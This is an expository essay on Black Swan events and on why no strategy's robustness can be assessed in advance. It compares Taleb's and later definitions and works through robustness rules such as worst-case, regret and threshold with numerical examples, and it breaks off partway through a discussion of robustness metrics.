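# Black Swan events and why no strategy's robustness can be fully assessed in advance

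## Black Swans and the question of robustness

A Black Swan is an event that lies outside what people expected, has extreme consequences, and looks explainable once it has happened. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, gave the term this meaning, chiefly in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. He argued that since people cannot predict such events, they should arrange their affairs to withstand them. A city choosing a flood defence, or a saver choosing a portfolio, wants to know before the shock comes whether the choice will hold up, but nobody has thought to check for the shocks that worry Taleb most.

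### The bird

About nineteen centuries ago, in *Satire 6*, the Roman satirist Juvenal imagined a wife who was handsome, charming, rich, fertile, well born and chaste, and called her "a prodigy as rare upon the earth as a black swan", meaning that no such woman existed. Europeans had only ever seen white swans, and according to *A rare bird*, an essay in The Conversation on the swan's history, "black swan" became a common phrase in several European languages for something that defied belief. Australian Geographic's *Black swan* reports that unicorns had more credibility in medieval Europe.

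The Dutch mariner Antonie Caen probably saw black swans in 1636, when he noted black birds "as large as swans" off the west coast of Australia. The famous sighting came in 1697, when Willem de Vlamingh's expedition found many of them on the river where Perth now stands. De Vlamingh recorded them without apparent surprise, writing, "They are quite black." His men took three to Batavia, now Jakarta, but the birds died before anyone could ship them to Europe, and the first live ones did not reach Europe until 1804. The Noongar people of the region already knew the bird and have ancestral stories about how it lost its white feathers.

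Philosophers have used the swan as an example of a generalization that fails. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that "All swans are white" had the unanimous testimony of the known world behind it and was still false. He concluded that never having met an exception is good evidence only if we have reason to think we would have known of any exceptions. He thought people can seldom be sure of that, and Europeans who had never seen Australia plainly had no grounds for being sure.

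Karl Popper (1959), the Austrian philosopher of science, wrote in *Popper's Deductivism* that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. The conclusion covers every swan, seen and unseen, and no finite collection of sightings covers that much. A single black swan, however, refutes it by deduction. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper called this an asymmetry between verifying and falsifying. He admitted that someone determined to save the generalization can always change a definition and declare that a black bird is not a swan, but he argued that scientific method should exclude such escapes. The owner of a failed plan can likewise always claim that the plan was robust but was not meant for that kind of flood.

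### Taleb's event

Taleb spent 21 years as a quantitative trader before he turned to research, according to the official biography on his website, Fooled by Randomness. He is a retired professor of risk engineering at New York University and an adviser to Universa Investments, a firm that sells protection against market crashes, so he has a commercial interest in the subject as well as a scholarly one. In his usage the capital letters separate the event from the bird. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, gives a Black Swan three attributes:

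- Rarity. It is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility".
- Extreme impact.
- Retrospective predictability. After the event people concoct explanations that make it look as though they could have foreseen it.

Taleb's examples of Black Swans include the outbreak of war in 1914, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the Internet. The last example shows that a Black Swan can be good luck.

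The discovery of actual black swans has only some of these features, since it upset a few beliefs but hurt nobody. In a footnote to *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue in a later edition, Taleb explains that philosophers had asked whether an exception is possible, whereas he is concerned with how large a role exceptional events play. He thinks the role is enormous, and writes that "a small number of Black Swans explain almost everything in our world." His list of examples cannot establish that, and he concedes in the same prologue that anecdotes chosen to fit a story are not evidence. But the difficulty of assessing robustness does not depend on this claim, because one unforeseen shock is enough to ruin a plan, whatever share of history such shocks account for.

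People disagree about which events count as Black Swans, partly because Taleb makes the answer depend on the observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the people who carried them out. Those attacks also show why defences are hard to assess. Taleb argues that if the authorities had thought such an attack plausible on September 10, aircraft would have had locked bulletproof doors and the attack would not have happened. A different attack might have happened instead, since an intelligent enemy looks for whatever the defender left out. Against such an enemy, thinking of a threat can make it less likely and shift the danger to one the defender has not considered.

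Taleb gives up on forecasting the particular event. He says in *On the Plumage of Birds* that working on robustness to errors is easier than improving predictions. He may well be right, but this helps only someone who can tell a robust arrangement from a fragile one.

### Shocks, tails and expected loss

A *shock* is any event that could damage a system or defeat a plan. For a household, a broken boiler or a lost job is a shock. A *strategy* is a plan, policy or design that someone chooses before knowing which shock will come, such as keeping three months' wages in savings.

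A *probability distribution* pairs the possible values of a quantity with how likely they are. Timing a commute for a year gives a rough one: thirty to forty minutes on most days, fifty on some, and two hours on the day a lorry overturned. The *tail* is the far end of the distribution, where values are extreme and rare, like the two-hour commute.

The tail of a distribution can be thin or fat. A thousand adults who average 70 kilograms weigh 70,000 kilograms in total. Adding the heaviest person ever recorded, who weighed somewhat over 600 kilograms, raises that total by less than one percent, because body weight has a thin tail. Wealth has a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate totals and averages. If the same thousand adults own 200,000 dollars each on average, they own 200 million in total. If a person with 200 billion dollars joins them, that person owns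 99.9 percent of the group's wealth.

When losses have a thin tail, a disastrous total tends to build up from many bad episodes, which gives people time to react, but when losses have a fat tail, it tends to arrive in one. Body weight and wealth illustrate the difference. If two strangers together weigh 240 kilograms, most likely both are heavy, whereas if they together own 36 million dollars, most likely one of them owns nearly all of it.

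*Expected loss* is the average loss, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. If a thief has a 2 percent chance each year of taking a 600-dollar bicycle, the owner's expected loss is 12 dollars a year. Expected loss is harder to estimate when much of it comes from rare disasters. Suppose a house has an even chance each year of 100 dollars' minor damage and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million-dollar disaster. The minor damage contributes 50 dollars a year to the expected loss and the disaster contributes 100, but the owner has a 99.5 percent chance of going fifty years without seeing the disaster. If the disaster's true probability were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be 1,050 dollars a year instead of 150, but fifty years without a disaster would still be 95 percent likely, so the owner's records would probably look the same.

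### The claim and the argument for it

*Robustness* means keeping acceptable performance under a stated set of shocks. Let *L(s, x)* be the loss that strategy *s* suffers under shock *x*, and *c* the largest loss its owner can accept. A *conditional assessment* shows that *L(s, x)* stays at or below *c* for every shock on a stated list, with losses calculated from a stated model. An *absolute assessment* would show this for every shock that could occur, without relying on a list or model. Its conclusion would have the same form as "all swans are white". Each shock the strategy survives supports that conclusion without proving it, as each white swan does, while a single shock that causes a loss above *c* refutes it.

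This section examines the claim that no strategy's robustness can be assessed absolutely in advance. The claim is stronger than the undisputed point that some assessments are wrong. Inspectors miss cracks and banks use careless figures, and more diligence would prevent many such errors. According to the claim, however, even the most diligent assessor can reach only a conditional verdict. This is compatible with planning being useful. Engineers can show that a cockpit door resists a given force, and passengers are right to value that result even though it covers only one danger among many. But if the claim is correct, no amount of such work can provide an unconditional guarantee.

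The argument for it runs as follows.

1. Robustness is always robustness to certain shocks, by a certain measure.
2. Having survived the past does not rule out a fatal shock in the future.
3. Data on past shocks do not fix how large a future shock can be.
4. Nobody can know that a list of possible shocks is complete.

Therefore every assessment of robustness is conditional.

It is easy to forget that robustness is relative to certain shocks, because people drop the qualification and simply call a bank or a building "robust". Taleb's example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built against Germany after the First World War. The line may have been an excellent obstacle to a frontal assault, but the German army went around it. Sometimes protection against one shock even creates exposure to another. Reinforced cockpit doors keep hijackers out, but in March 2015 one of them kept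 out the captain of a Germanwings airliner while his co-pilot flew it into the Alps.

The fact that robustness is relative to a set of shocks does not by itself show that it can't be fully assessed in advance, because a critic can propose assessing the strategy against the set of all shocks that could occur. The remaining premises address this objection. A long record of survival does not establish robustness against everything, because a strategy that will fail tomorrow can have the same record. The turkey in Taleb's best-known story is fed every day until the farmer comes to kill it. Calculating the worst possible shock from the data and building to withstand it is also hard because, as with the house that had fifty calm years, the observations needed are the ones most likely to be missing.

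Testing a strategy against a list of shocks cannot fully establish its robustness, because the list may omit events that nobody involved has thought of. In decision theory's textbook case of uncertainty, the decision maker knows the possible events and what each would bring, but not their probabilities. *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (2018) defines Black Swans by a more severe ignorance, in which the decision maker does not know the full set of possible events. The missing events are the "unknown unknowns" that Donald Rumsfeld made famous as US defence secretary. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025), a paper about mobile phone networks, concludes that resilience strategies that rely mainly on a list of damaging events are unlikely to succeed.

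The argument rules out three ways of assessing robustness absolutely, and its conclusion follows only if there is no fourth. The obvious candidate for a fourth is a strategy that caps the loss whatever the cause. A gambler who takes ten dollars to the casino and leaves everything else at home can lose only ten dollars, whichever cards turn up and whether or not anyone imagined them. A defender of the argument has to reply that the cap itself rests on assumptions, for instance that nobody robs the gambler's house in the meantime. The claim depends partly on whether that reply holds for every cap or only for badly designed ones.

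Another objection is that the argument proves too much. On Popper's account, every general statement about the world is open to refutation, yet people still trust the laws of physics. If robustness is uncertain only in the way that everything is, the argument adds little. But Mill observed that some generalizations need far less evidence than others. People accept a chemist's report on the properties of a new substance as true everywhere after one careful experiment, while all the black crows ever seen would not outweigh one good witness to a grey one. The argument therefore matters in practice only where the conditions attached to an assessment are fairly likely to fail and the failure would do serious damage. An assessment of how much weight a steel beam will bear is probably closer to the chemist's result, whereas an assessment of whether a bank will survive the next twenty years is more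 like the generalization about crows.

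## Which events count as Black Swans

Anyone who promises that a bank or a flood barrier will withstand Black Swans has to know which events count, but people who study extreme events disagree about this. Taleb calls the COVID-19 pandemic a white swan, meaning a high-impact event that was certain to happen. Barth and Schreft (2025) call it a Black Swan in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They disagree with Taleb more about what the term means than about the pandemic itself.

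### Whose surprise

Taleb counts the September 2001 attacks as a Black Swan for the victims but not for the attackers because, as Barth and Schreft report, he thinks it is a mistake to seek a definition that holds for every observer. The swan example also depends on the observer. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2020) remark in *Dragons, black swans and decisions* that for the Australians who already knew the bird, the Black Swan was the appearance of tall white humans.

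Whether an event is a Black Swan therefore depends on the observer and the moment, just as a fact is news only to someone at some time. Two historians can agree about everything that happened on September 11 and still classify it differently, because one is thinking of the public and the other of the intelligence services. Worse, an observer who knows less has more Black Swans. If a regulator excused banks' losses from Black Swans, a bank could get more of its losses excused by not looking for risks.

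Mueller and Stewart (2016) argue in *The curse of the Black Swan* that whether a shock has extreme consequences depends mostly on how people react, which can be as hard to foresee as the shock itself. In 1985 a bomb brought down an Air India airliner that had left Canada, killing 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Canada had about a tenth of the population of the United States, so its loss was proportionally about as large as the American loss in the September 11 attacks. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, whereas the United States went to war. Mueller and Stewart add that Taleb's definition suffers from selection bias because it excludes shocking surprises that lead to little. If they are right, anyone assessing how large a shock could be must also guess at decisions that people have not yet made.

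### Rare and unpredictable

To call an event rare is to say, at least roughly, how often it happens. A hundred-year flood has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any given year, and an engineer needs a probability distribution of water levels to work that out. But if nothing in the past pointed to an event, nobody has a distribution from which to estimate how often it happens. Barth and Schreft argue that only an event people already expect to happen now and then can be rare, so a Black Swan cannot be both rare and beyond all expectation.

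A treasurer who thinks of Black Swans as rare will buy better forecasts and more insurance, but neither helps against an event that nobody has conceived. Treating the unknown as rare can even do harm. Before the 2008 crisis, the insurer AIG sold large numbers of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a debt goes bad, on securities backed by American mortgages because it believed a nationwide collapse in house prices was very unlikely. The collapse was rare only according to a mistaken model, and AIG took on losses it would otherwise have avoided because it trusted that model.

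Taleb could reply that rarity, like surprise, is relative to the observer, so a "rare" event is one far outside what that person's experience suggests, whatever its true frequency. This removes the contradiction, but "rare" then adds nothing to "unexpected". Taleb comes close to dropping rarity in a passage quoted in *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, an article from GARP, an association of risk managers. He writes that grey swans are extreme events people can model, while Black Swans are about unknown unknowns.

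Taleb requires that nothing in the past point convincingly to a Black Swan, a requirement Mueller and Stewart find hard to apply. Before 2001, people had mused for years about hijackers flying an airliner into a prominent target, and many believed that terrorists who seized an airliner in 1994 had meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. So something in the past did point to the September 11 attacks, but Taleb gives no threshold for how much evidence counts as convincing.

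### From risk to unknown unknowns

Most attempts to repair the definition rely on a distinction drawn by the American economist Frank Knight in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under what he called risk, people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as a casino does at roulette. Under uncertainty they do not, as when a firm launches a product unlike anything on the market. Barth and Schreft note that Knight never stated whether people facing uncertainty at least know what the possible outcomes are, although he implied that they do. Later writers went beyond him and sorted events by how much people know about them:

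- A *known known* is an event whose possibility and probability people both know, such as a bad flu season.
- A *known unknown* is an event they know to be possible but cannot give a reliable probability, such as a war between two rival states.
- An *unknown unknown* is an event that nobody involved has thought of.
- An *unknown known* is an event that the assessor has missed but that somebody else knows about.

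Writers define "known unknowns" differently. Econbrowser's *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019) describes a World Bank report that uses the term for risks with a known distribution, which Barth and Schreft call "known knowns."

People who treat a probability as a degree of belief object to Knight's distinction because they can assign a probability to any event they consider. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide for the offshore industry, adopts this view of probability but keeps much of the purpose of Knight's distinction. An analyst might assign a probability of 50 percent both to heads on a coin toss and to a possible terrorist attack, although the knowledge behind the first figure is very strong and the knowledge behind the second may be extremely weak. The association therefore wants analysts to report the strength of their knowledge alongside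 the probability. This deals with known unknowns but not with unknown unknowns, because people can assign probabilities only to events they have thought of.

### Redefining the term

Barth and Schreft keep unpredictability as a criterion but drop rarity. They sort events by magnitude and by how aware people were of them beforehand. Events of low or moderate impact are "ducks", regardless of prior awareness. Events of high or extreme impact are swans, and prior awareness determines their colour. A white swan is a known known that fits existing models, a grey swan is a known unknown that forces people to recalibrate their models, and a Black Swan is an unknown unknown that shows that the models were wrong in critical ways.

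The same kind of event can be a Black Swan at first and a grey or white swan later. After the first bank panic, people know that panics happen, so later ones are grey, and they become white once institutions such as deposit insurance have made them manageable. The change can also go the other way. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, regulators learned that online banking and large uninsured deposits had made faster runs possible. A strategy that was robust to white swans of one kind may therefore face a grey or black swan of the same kind later.

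Barth and Schreft say that their definition avoids the subjectivity of Taleb's because it depends on what common wisdom held possible, not on what a particular person expected. But common wisdom is also a point of view, held collectively, and they have to decide whose wisdom is common. They also apply the scheme unevenly. They classify past events by official intervention, news coverage, coordination between jurisdictions, adaptation by private firms, and legislation. All five measure the response, which Mueller and Stewart show can be out of proportion to the event, and none directly measures what people knew beforehand. Barth and Schreft call the 1993 World Trade Center bombing grey because it did limited harm, although their definitions use harm to separate swans from ducks, not to determine colour.

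By contrast, the Norwegian risk analyst Terje Aven, in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (2015), defines a Black Swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs. He distinguishes unknown unknowns, unknown knowns, and events that the assessor considered but judged too improbable to worry about. Flage and Aven (2015), in *Emerging risk*, therefore count even some known knowns as Black Swans, whereas Barth and Schreft would call them white.

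This definition's breadth is both its main weakness and what makes it useful. Ale and colleagues complain that writers have stretched the term to cover any event whose probability someone underestimated, and would reserve it for true unknown unknowns. Their own example suggests that these are hard to find. In 2000 the Millennium Bridge in London swayed so badly that its owners had to close it, because walkers had unconsciously fallen into step with small sideways movements of the deck. Ale and colleagues present this as a real surprise, but Japanese engineers had described the same effect on a crowded footbridge in 1993. On Aven's scheme it was an unknown known rather than an unknown unknown, because the designers could have learned of it by searching the literature.

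In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"* (2012), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford University, uses Black Swans to represent epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and perfect storms to represent aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. In a perfect storm, several familiar events coincide. According to Stanford's press release *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), she holds that analysts can estimate the probability of such a coincidence beforehand, because people have seen each of the component events and how they depend on one another.

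Dependence between failures can make a disaster much more likely. Suppose a power plant loses its cooling only if the grid, the backup generators and the spare pumps all fail, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if a single flood would disable all three, and such a flood comes once in a thousand years, the chance is at least one in a thousand. An analyst who misses the flood would underestimate the risk by a factor of at least a thousand, even if the analysis included every part of the plant.

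Paté-Cornell thinks true Black Swans are extremely rare and gives the AIDS virus as one of very few examples. She may be right that warning signs precede most disasters, but that does not guarantee they will precede the next one.

*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) offers a third way to resolve the tension between rare and unpredictable. It treats a Black Swan as an event that is rare in the world but that the decision maker believes is impossible. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which each action taken in a given situation brings a reward and leads to new situations with certain probabilities. The real process does not change over time, but the decision maker has a distorted view of both its rewards and its probabilities. Lee and colleagues adapt these two distortions from psychological research on how people misjudge gains,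 losses and odds.

A situation and an action together form a Black Swan when they meet two conditions. Let *r* be the true reward, which is negative for a loss, and *u(r)* the reward the decision maker perceives.

1. *r* − *u(r)* < −*C*, where *C* is a large constant, so the true loss exceeds the perceived loss by more than *C*.
2. The true probability lies between zero and a small number *ε*, but the decision maker's distorted probabilities leave no room for the event at all.

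Suppose a lender would lose 1,000 dollars if a borrower defaulted, but imagines losing only 100. Then *r* − *u(r)* is −900, which meets the first condition if *C* is 500. The second condition also holds if the true probability of default is 0.2 percent, *ε* is 1 percent and the lender treats default as impossible.

Lee and colleagues prove that the distortions do not change which choice is best in single-step decisions, but can do so in decisions with two steps and three possible situations. They also prove that as the decision maker gathers more experience, its estimates converge on the values of the perceived world. Under certain conditions, a gap between the perceived and real values remains however long it learns, because it perceives all its experience through the same distortion.

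Their motivating example is Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008. They argue that in its last 72 hours only investors' perception changed, while the bank's capacity to bear losses stayed the same. The example is weak because a bank of that kind depends on short-term loans, so when lenders lose confidence they withdraw their money and the bank's real situation changes too. The definition also assumes that there is a true probability and a true loss to compare with the decision maker's beliefs. An analyst can make that comparison inside a model, but a planner cannot observe the undistorted world and so cannot use the definition to identify Black Swans beforehand.

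### Four disputed events

Applied to well-known shocks, these definitions give conflicting results.

| Event | Judged a Black Swan by | Judged something else by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 attacks | Taleb, for most observers; Barth and Schreft; Mueller and Stewart | Taleb, for the attackers |
| 2008 financial crisis | Barth and Schreft; Mueller and Stewart, by Taleb's own definition | Taleb; Ale and colleagues |
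| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Mueller and Stewart, possibly, because of the reaction | Barth and Schreft (white swan); Paté-Cornell; Ale and colleagues |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Barth and Schreft | Taleb (white swan) |

Taleb denies that the 2008 crisis was a Black Swan, which conflicts with his own definition. He compares it to the crash of a plane with an incompetent pilot, which is bound to happen sooner or later. Ale and colleagues also think the crisis was predictable, because banks were lending to people who could not repay. Mueller and Stewart find Taleb's denial puzzling, because the timing of the crash and the extent of the damage astonished most people. Barth and Schreft count the crisis as a Black Swan because it revealed how closely financial firms were connected.

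Barth and Schreft call the Fukushima accident a white swan because nuclear engineers had learned from Chernobyl that reactors can melt down and what follows when they do. Paté-Cornell also denies that it was a Black Swan, but her reason is that the plant's designers ignored earthquakes in 869 and 1611 that had caused similar tsunamis. Under Aven's definition, the accident was a Black Swan for the people responsible if they knew of such tsunamis and dismissed them as too improbable, though they would still be to blame.

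Much of the disagreement comes from how specifically people describe the event. Barth and Schreft acknowledge that experts had long warned of a global pandemic, but they count the speed of worldwide transmission and the interdependence of supply chains as new in COVID-19. People expected "a pandemic" but not COVID-19 in its full detail, and the same holds for almost any disaster. Even AIDS, Paté-Cornell's example of a true Black Swan, was foreseeable as "a new infectious disease".

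When assessing a strategy, the natural level of detail for describing an event is enough to work out how the strategy would perform. The SARS outbreak of 2003 infected about 8,000 people and killed fewer than 800, partly because patients were most infectious in their second week, well after symptoms began. Health authorities could stop it by isolating people who were visibly ill. COVID-19 came from a closely related virus but spread most readily before symptoms or soon after they began, and the same strategy could not contain it. A planner in 2019 who had "coronavirus pandemic" on the list of shocks, with SARS as the model, would have named the right threat but misjudged how well the plan would work. The list lacked the one detail the plan depended on, and that matters more than whether COVID-19 was a Black Swan for that planner.

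### Dragon-kings

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes, thinks the vocabulary of Black Swans encourages fatalism. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) calls it a myth that unforeseeable outliers rule financial markets. He argues that many crises are *dragon-kings*, extreme events produced by identifiable mechanisms through which a system amplifies its own movements. They look like outliers partly because analysts measure them badly. A market that falls 3 percent on each of ten successive days loses 26 percent of its value without any single day standing out. Sornette finds that large cumulative falls of this kind form a separate statistical class.

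In a bubble, rising prices typically attract buyers, some of whom borrow to buy more, and their purchases push prices up further. Eventually so much depends on continued growth that a small fall forces indebted owners to sell, which deepens the fall. According to Sornette, systems approaching such a threshold recover more slowly from small disturbances, their parts move more closely together, and their fluctuations grow. These warning signs do not give the date of the collapse, so he compares the forecaster to a doctor who recognizes a dangerous condition without knowing when the patient will fall ill.

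Sornette writes that his group successfully warned of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major corrections in the Chinese stock market. He and Wei-Xing Zhou posted the housing forecast in a June 2005 paper, so it was not invented afterwards. However, he supports both claims only with his own group's papers and does not report how many of its warnings were false alarms. Someone who declared a bubble in every booming market would also have warned of every crash that followed a boom, so a few successes cannot establish accuracy without a count of the false alarms.

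Sornette's group took a step towards such a test in 2009 with the Financial Bubble Experiment, recording forecasts of when bubbles would end and checking them later. This is a better design than picking out successes, though the group was again judging its own forecasts. On present evidence, Sornette has made a good case that some crises have detectable causes, but a weaker case that he can reliably detect them in time.

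If Sornette is right, some supposed Black Swans are Black Swans only for people who were not watching, which is close to Aven's position. Glette-Iversen and Aven (2021), in *On the meaning of and relationship between dragon-kings, black swans*, consider the relationship between the two ideas still unclear despite considerable research. The overlap matters less for assessing robustness than the limits of Sornette's method. His warning signs apply to collapses that develop within a system. They do not help predict outside shocks, such as a new virus reaching a healthy economy, and a warning that a crash is near does not establish how deep it will be.

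### Naming a Black Swan in advance

Barth and Schreft hold that people can classify an event only after it has happened. For unknown unknowns, this follows from the definition. Nobody can truthfully say "this particular event is an unknown unknown for me", because naming the event requires thinking of it.

Thekdi and Aven (2023) note in *Risk science applied to major risk events in history* that, in hindsight, many supposed Black Swans seem foreseeable. But Taleb included in his definition that people afterwards find explanations that make the event seem predictable, and Mueller and Stewart reply that people, especially historians, do this for virtually all events. A convincing story about why a disaster was foreseeable is therefore poor evidence that it was. Sornette and Dmitry Chernov examined more than 500 disasters, including Challenger and Chernobyl, and found that organizations had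 suppressed signs of danger. But a collection of disasters cannot show how often similar signs appeared without a disaster following. Evidence dated before the event, such as the records of the waves of 869 and 1611, is much better, though it doesn't show how many other warnings competed for attention.

Planners' options depend on the definition. Under Barth and Schreft's, no planner can include a Black Swan in a stress test, and the sensible response is general preparation, for which they propose a principle of resilience. Under Aven's, planners can look for two of the three types. The Norwegian association accordingly urges its industry to detect Black Swans in time, which would be contradictory if the term meant only unknown unknowns. An offshore operator can ask outsiders what its own analysts have missed. It can also review the events it dismissed as too improbable and the assumptions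 behind those judgments, such as a belief that crews always follow a certain procedure.

Such a review is most useful when the operator writes and dates it before anything goes wrong. Paté-Cornell complains that governments and companies use "black swan" as an excuse for poor planning, and a dated record lets investigators check that excuse. If the record shows that the operator considered the event and dismissed it, investigators can examine the reasons given. If the record omits the event but someone else warned of it, investigators can ask why nobody consulted that person.

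## What it means to call a strategy robust

A complete claim of robustness names the strategy, the set of shocks, a measure of performance and a threshold beyond which performance counts as failure. An offshore operator that lists the events it has considered supplies one of these parts, the set of shocks. In the symbols introduced earlier, strategy *s* is robust to a set of shocks *X* if its loss *L(s, x)* stays at or below the threshold *c* for every *x* in *X*.

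Someone who is free to choose *X* and *c* can make any strategy count as robust. Every strategy is robust to an empty set of shocks, and even a bank that loses all its depositors' money is robust if its owners set *c* high enough. Adding a shock to *X* can make a robust strategy no longer robust, but never the reverse. A strategy that is robust to one set of shocks is therefore robust to any subset of it, but may not be robust to a larger set.

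Put this way, the argument's first premise is close to a definition, so few people would dispute it. It matters because reasonable people choose the parts differently, and a strategy can look much more or less robust as a result.

The Colorado River shows how many choices go into one assessment. It supplies roughly 40 million people in the southwestern United States, and by 2023 a long drought had drained its two largest reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, to about a quarter of their capacity. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, has been comparing alternative operating rules for the years after 2026. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that analysts simulate every alternative under 400 possible sequences of river flow, then rank the alternatives by the share of sequences in which each maintains a chosen level of performance. The Bureau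 stresses that the results compare the alternatives and do not give the likelihood of any outcome. Such a *comparative assessment* ranks strategies by robustness under stated conditions and leaves open whether even the best one is good enough.

The analysts took 200 of the sequences from three existing collections. They chose the other 200 from two further collections, using an algorithm that picks the sequences least like those already selected. They first discarded 996 of the 5,600 sequences in one of these two collections because they considered the high flows implausible, though they kept some very wet sequences from other sources. But wet years can also defeat an operating plan, for instance by forcing operators to use the spillway at Glen Canyon Dam, so judging which floods are credible affects how often each alternative passes. According to RiverWare, the modelling software used for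 the river, the final environmental statement also relies on 400 sequences.

### Resilience and antifragility

*Resilience* means recovering from a shock, even if performance drops for a time. A shop that stays open through a flood is robust to it, while a shop that closes for two weeks and then trades as before is resilient. The distinction depends partly on the measure. Only the shop that stayed open passes if the owners look at takings in the week of the flood, but both may pass if they look at the whole year.

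In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling gave "resilience" its modern scientific meaning, a system's ability to absorb change and persist. He used "stability" for the ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance. In the forests of eastern Canada, outbreaks of the spruce budworm, an insect, kill huge numbers of fir trees every few decades. Insect and tree numbers swing wildly, so the forest is unstable, yet the same species have persisted through many outbreaks. Holling argued that the outbreaks help them persist together, because fir would otherwise crowd out the spruce and birch. A forester who measured only this year's standing fir could not tell that the species persist or that the outbreaks help.

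Resilience needs the same qualifications as robustness. Stephen Carpenter, an American ecologist, and his colleagues made this point in the title of their 2001 paper, *From Metaphor to Measurement: Resilience of What to What?* They also observed that resilience can be undesirable, since polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient.

Robustness has no settled definition. In his doctoral thesis *When the Black Swan looms*, Nieuwborg (2025) found that the meaning of resilience had stayed vague even as the pandemic made the word ubiquitous. He treats robustness as one aspect of resilience, alongside fragility, adaptation and transformation. STOWA's *Robustness of fresh water*, a Dutch fact sheet for water managers, separates system robustness from decision robustness. A dike that holds back every flood is robust as a system, but the decision to build it could still turn out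 badly if most people leave the land behind it.

Taleb adds a third category in *Antifragile* (2012): "the resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better". His "resilient" is close to what engineers call robust. *Antifragility*, which Taleb connects with how gains and losses accelerate as a shock grows, means gaining from variation and shocks within some range. For example, a repair firm earns more after a storm that damages a hundred roofs, but not after one that also destroys its vans. So anyone who calls a strategy antifragile also has to specify the shocks and the measure.

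### Three strategies and three rules

Suppose a manufacturer is choosing among three strategies for buying parts. The lean strategy is to order from one cheap supplier and keep almost no stock. The stockpiling strategy is to keep months of parts in stock. The two-supplier strategy is to pay more for parts but be able to switch if one supplier fails. The manufacturer considers three states of the world and estimates each strategy's profit in all three, on a scale where the lean strategy earns 100 in an ordinary year.

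| Strategy | Ordinary year | Supplier failure | Demand surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 100 | 20 | 95 |
| Stockpile | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Two suppliers | 85 | 50 | 75 |

The *worst-case rule*, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, ranks strategies by their lowest payoff. A manufacturer who follows it builds the stockpile, because its lowest payoff is 60, compared with 50 for using two suppliers and 20 for the lean strategy.

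The *regret rule*, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each payoff with the highest payoff any of the strategies would have earned in the same state. In a supplier failure the highest is 60, so a lean firm that earns 20 has a regret of 40. The stockpile's largest regret is 30, in an ordinary year. With two suppliers the largest regret is 20, in a demand surge, so a manufacturer who wants to minimize the largest regret chooses two suppliers.

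The *threshold rule* counts the states in which a strategy does acceptably well. If the owners need a profit of at least 80, the lean strategy succeeds in two states, the two-supplier strategy in one, and the stockpile strategy in none.

Three analysts could thus start from the same figures, make no mistakes and each recommend a different strategy as the most robust. Now suppose a colleague asks what would happen if the warehouse burned down. The lean firm, with little stock there, would earn 95. A firm with a stockpile would earn 5, and one with two suppliers would earn 60.

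| Strategy | Worst payoff | Worst payoff with fire | Largest regret | Largest regret with fire | States at 80 or above | States at 80 or above with fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Stockpile | 60 | 5 | 30 | 90 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Two suppliers | 50 | 50 | 20 | 35 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

The stockpile falls from first place to last under the worst-case rule, although nothing about it has changed. Using two suppliers still has the smallest maximum regret, but its lead over the lean strategy has shrunk from 20 points to 5.

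Each rule also has its own weakness. The worst-case rule gives no guidance when some state ruins every strategy equally. If the manufacturer adds a war to the states it considers, and the war leaves all three strategies at zero, the rule ranks them equally, even if their results differ in every other state.

The regret rule's choice depends on which alternatives are compared. Suppose someone proposes making the parts in-house, which would earn 40 in an ordinary year, 95 in a supplier failure and 40 in a demand surge. In the original three states, the largest regret then becomes 75 for the lean strategy, 35 for the stockpile, 45 for two suppliers and 60 for in-house production. The manufacturer who would have chosen two suppliers now chooses the stockpile, even though the only change was adding an option that the rule doesn't select.

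The threshold rule's result depends heavily on the threshold the owners set. If they need 60 instead of 80, the stockpile passes in all three original states and comes first. The rule also treats a near miss the same as a ruinous loss, and its result changes if someone counts the demand surge twice by splitting it into a spring surge and an autumn surge.

The rules for judging robustness sometimes favor the same strategy. CEVE 421/521's *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, a set of university course notes, compares a low, a medium and a high dike. Under low, medium and high sea-level rise, the net benefits in millions of dollars are 9, 2 and −6 for the low dike, 3, 4 and 1 for the medium one, and −2, 3 and 8 for the high one. The medium dike has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret, and it is the only one that never loses money. When the middle option is a real compromise, an analyst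 can often defend it by several rules at once.

### Rankings of real plans

In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues compared ten measures of robustness on three water problems to find out how often the rules conflict outside invented examples. They describe every measure as having three steps. The analyst first decides whether to use raw performance, regret, or a pass or fail result, then chooses which futures to count, such as all of them or only the worst. Finally, the analyst combines the results into one number, for instance by averaging them or measuring how much they vary.

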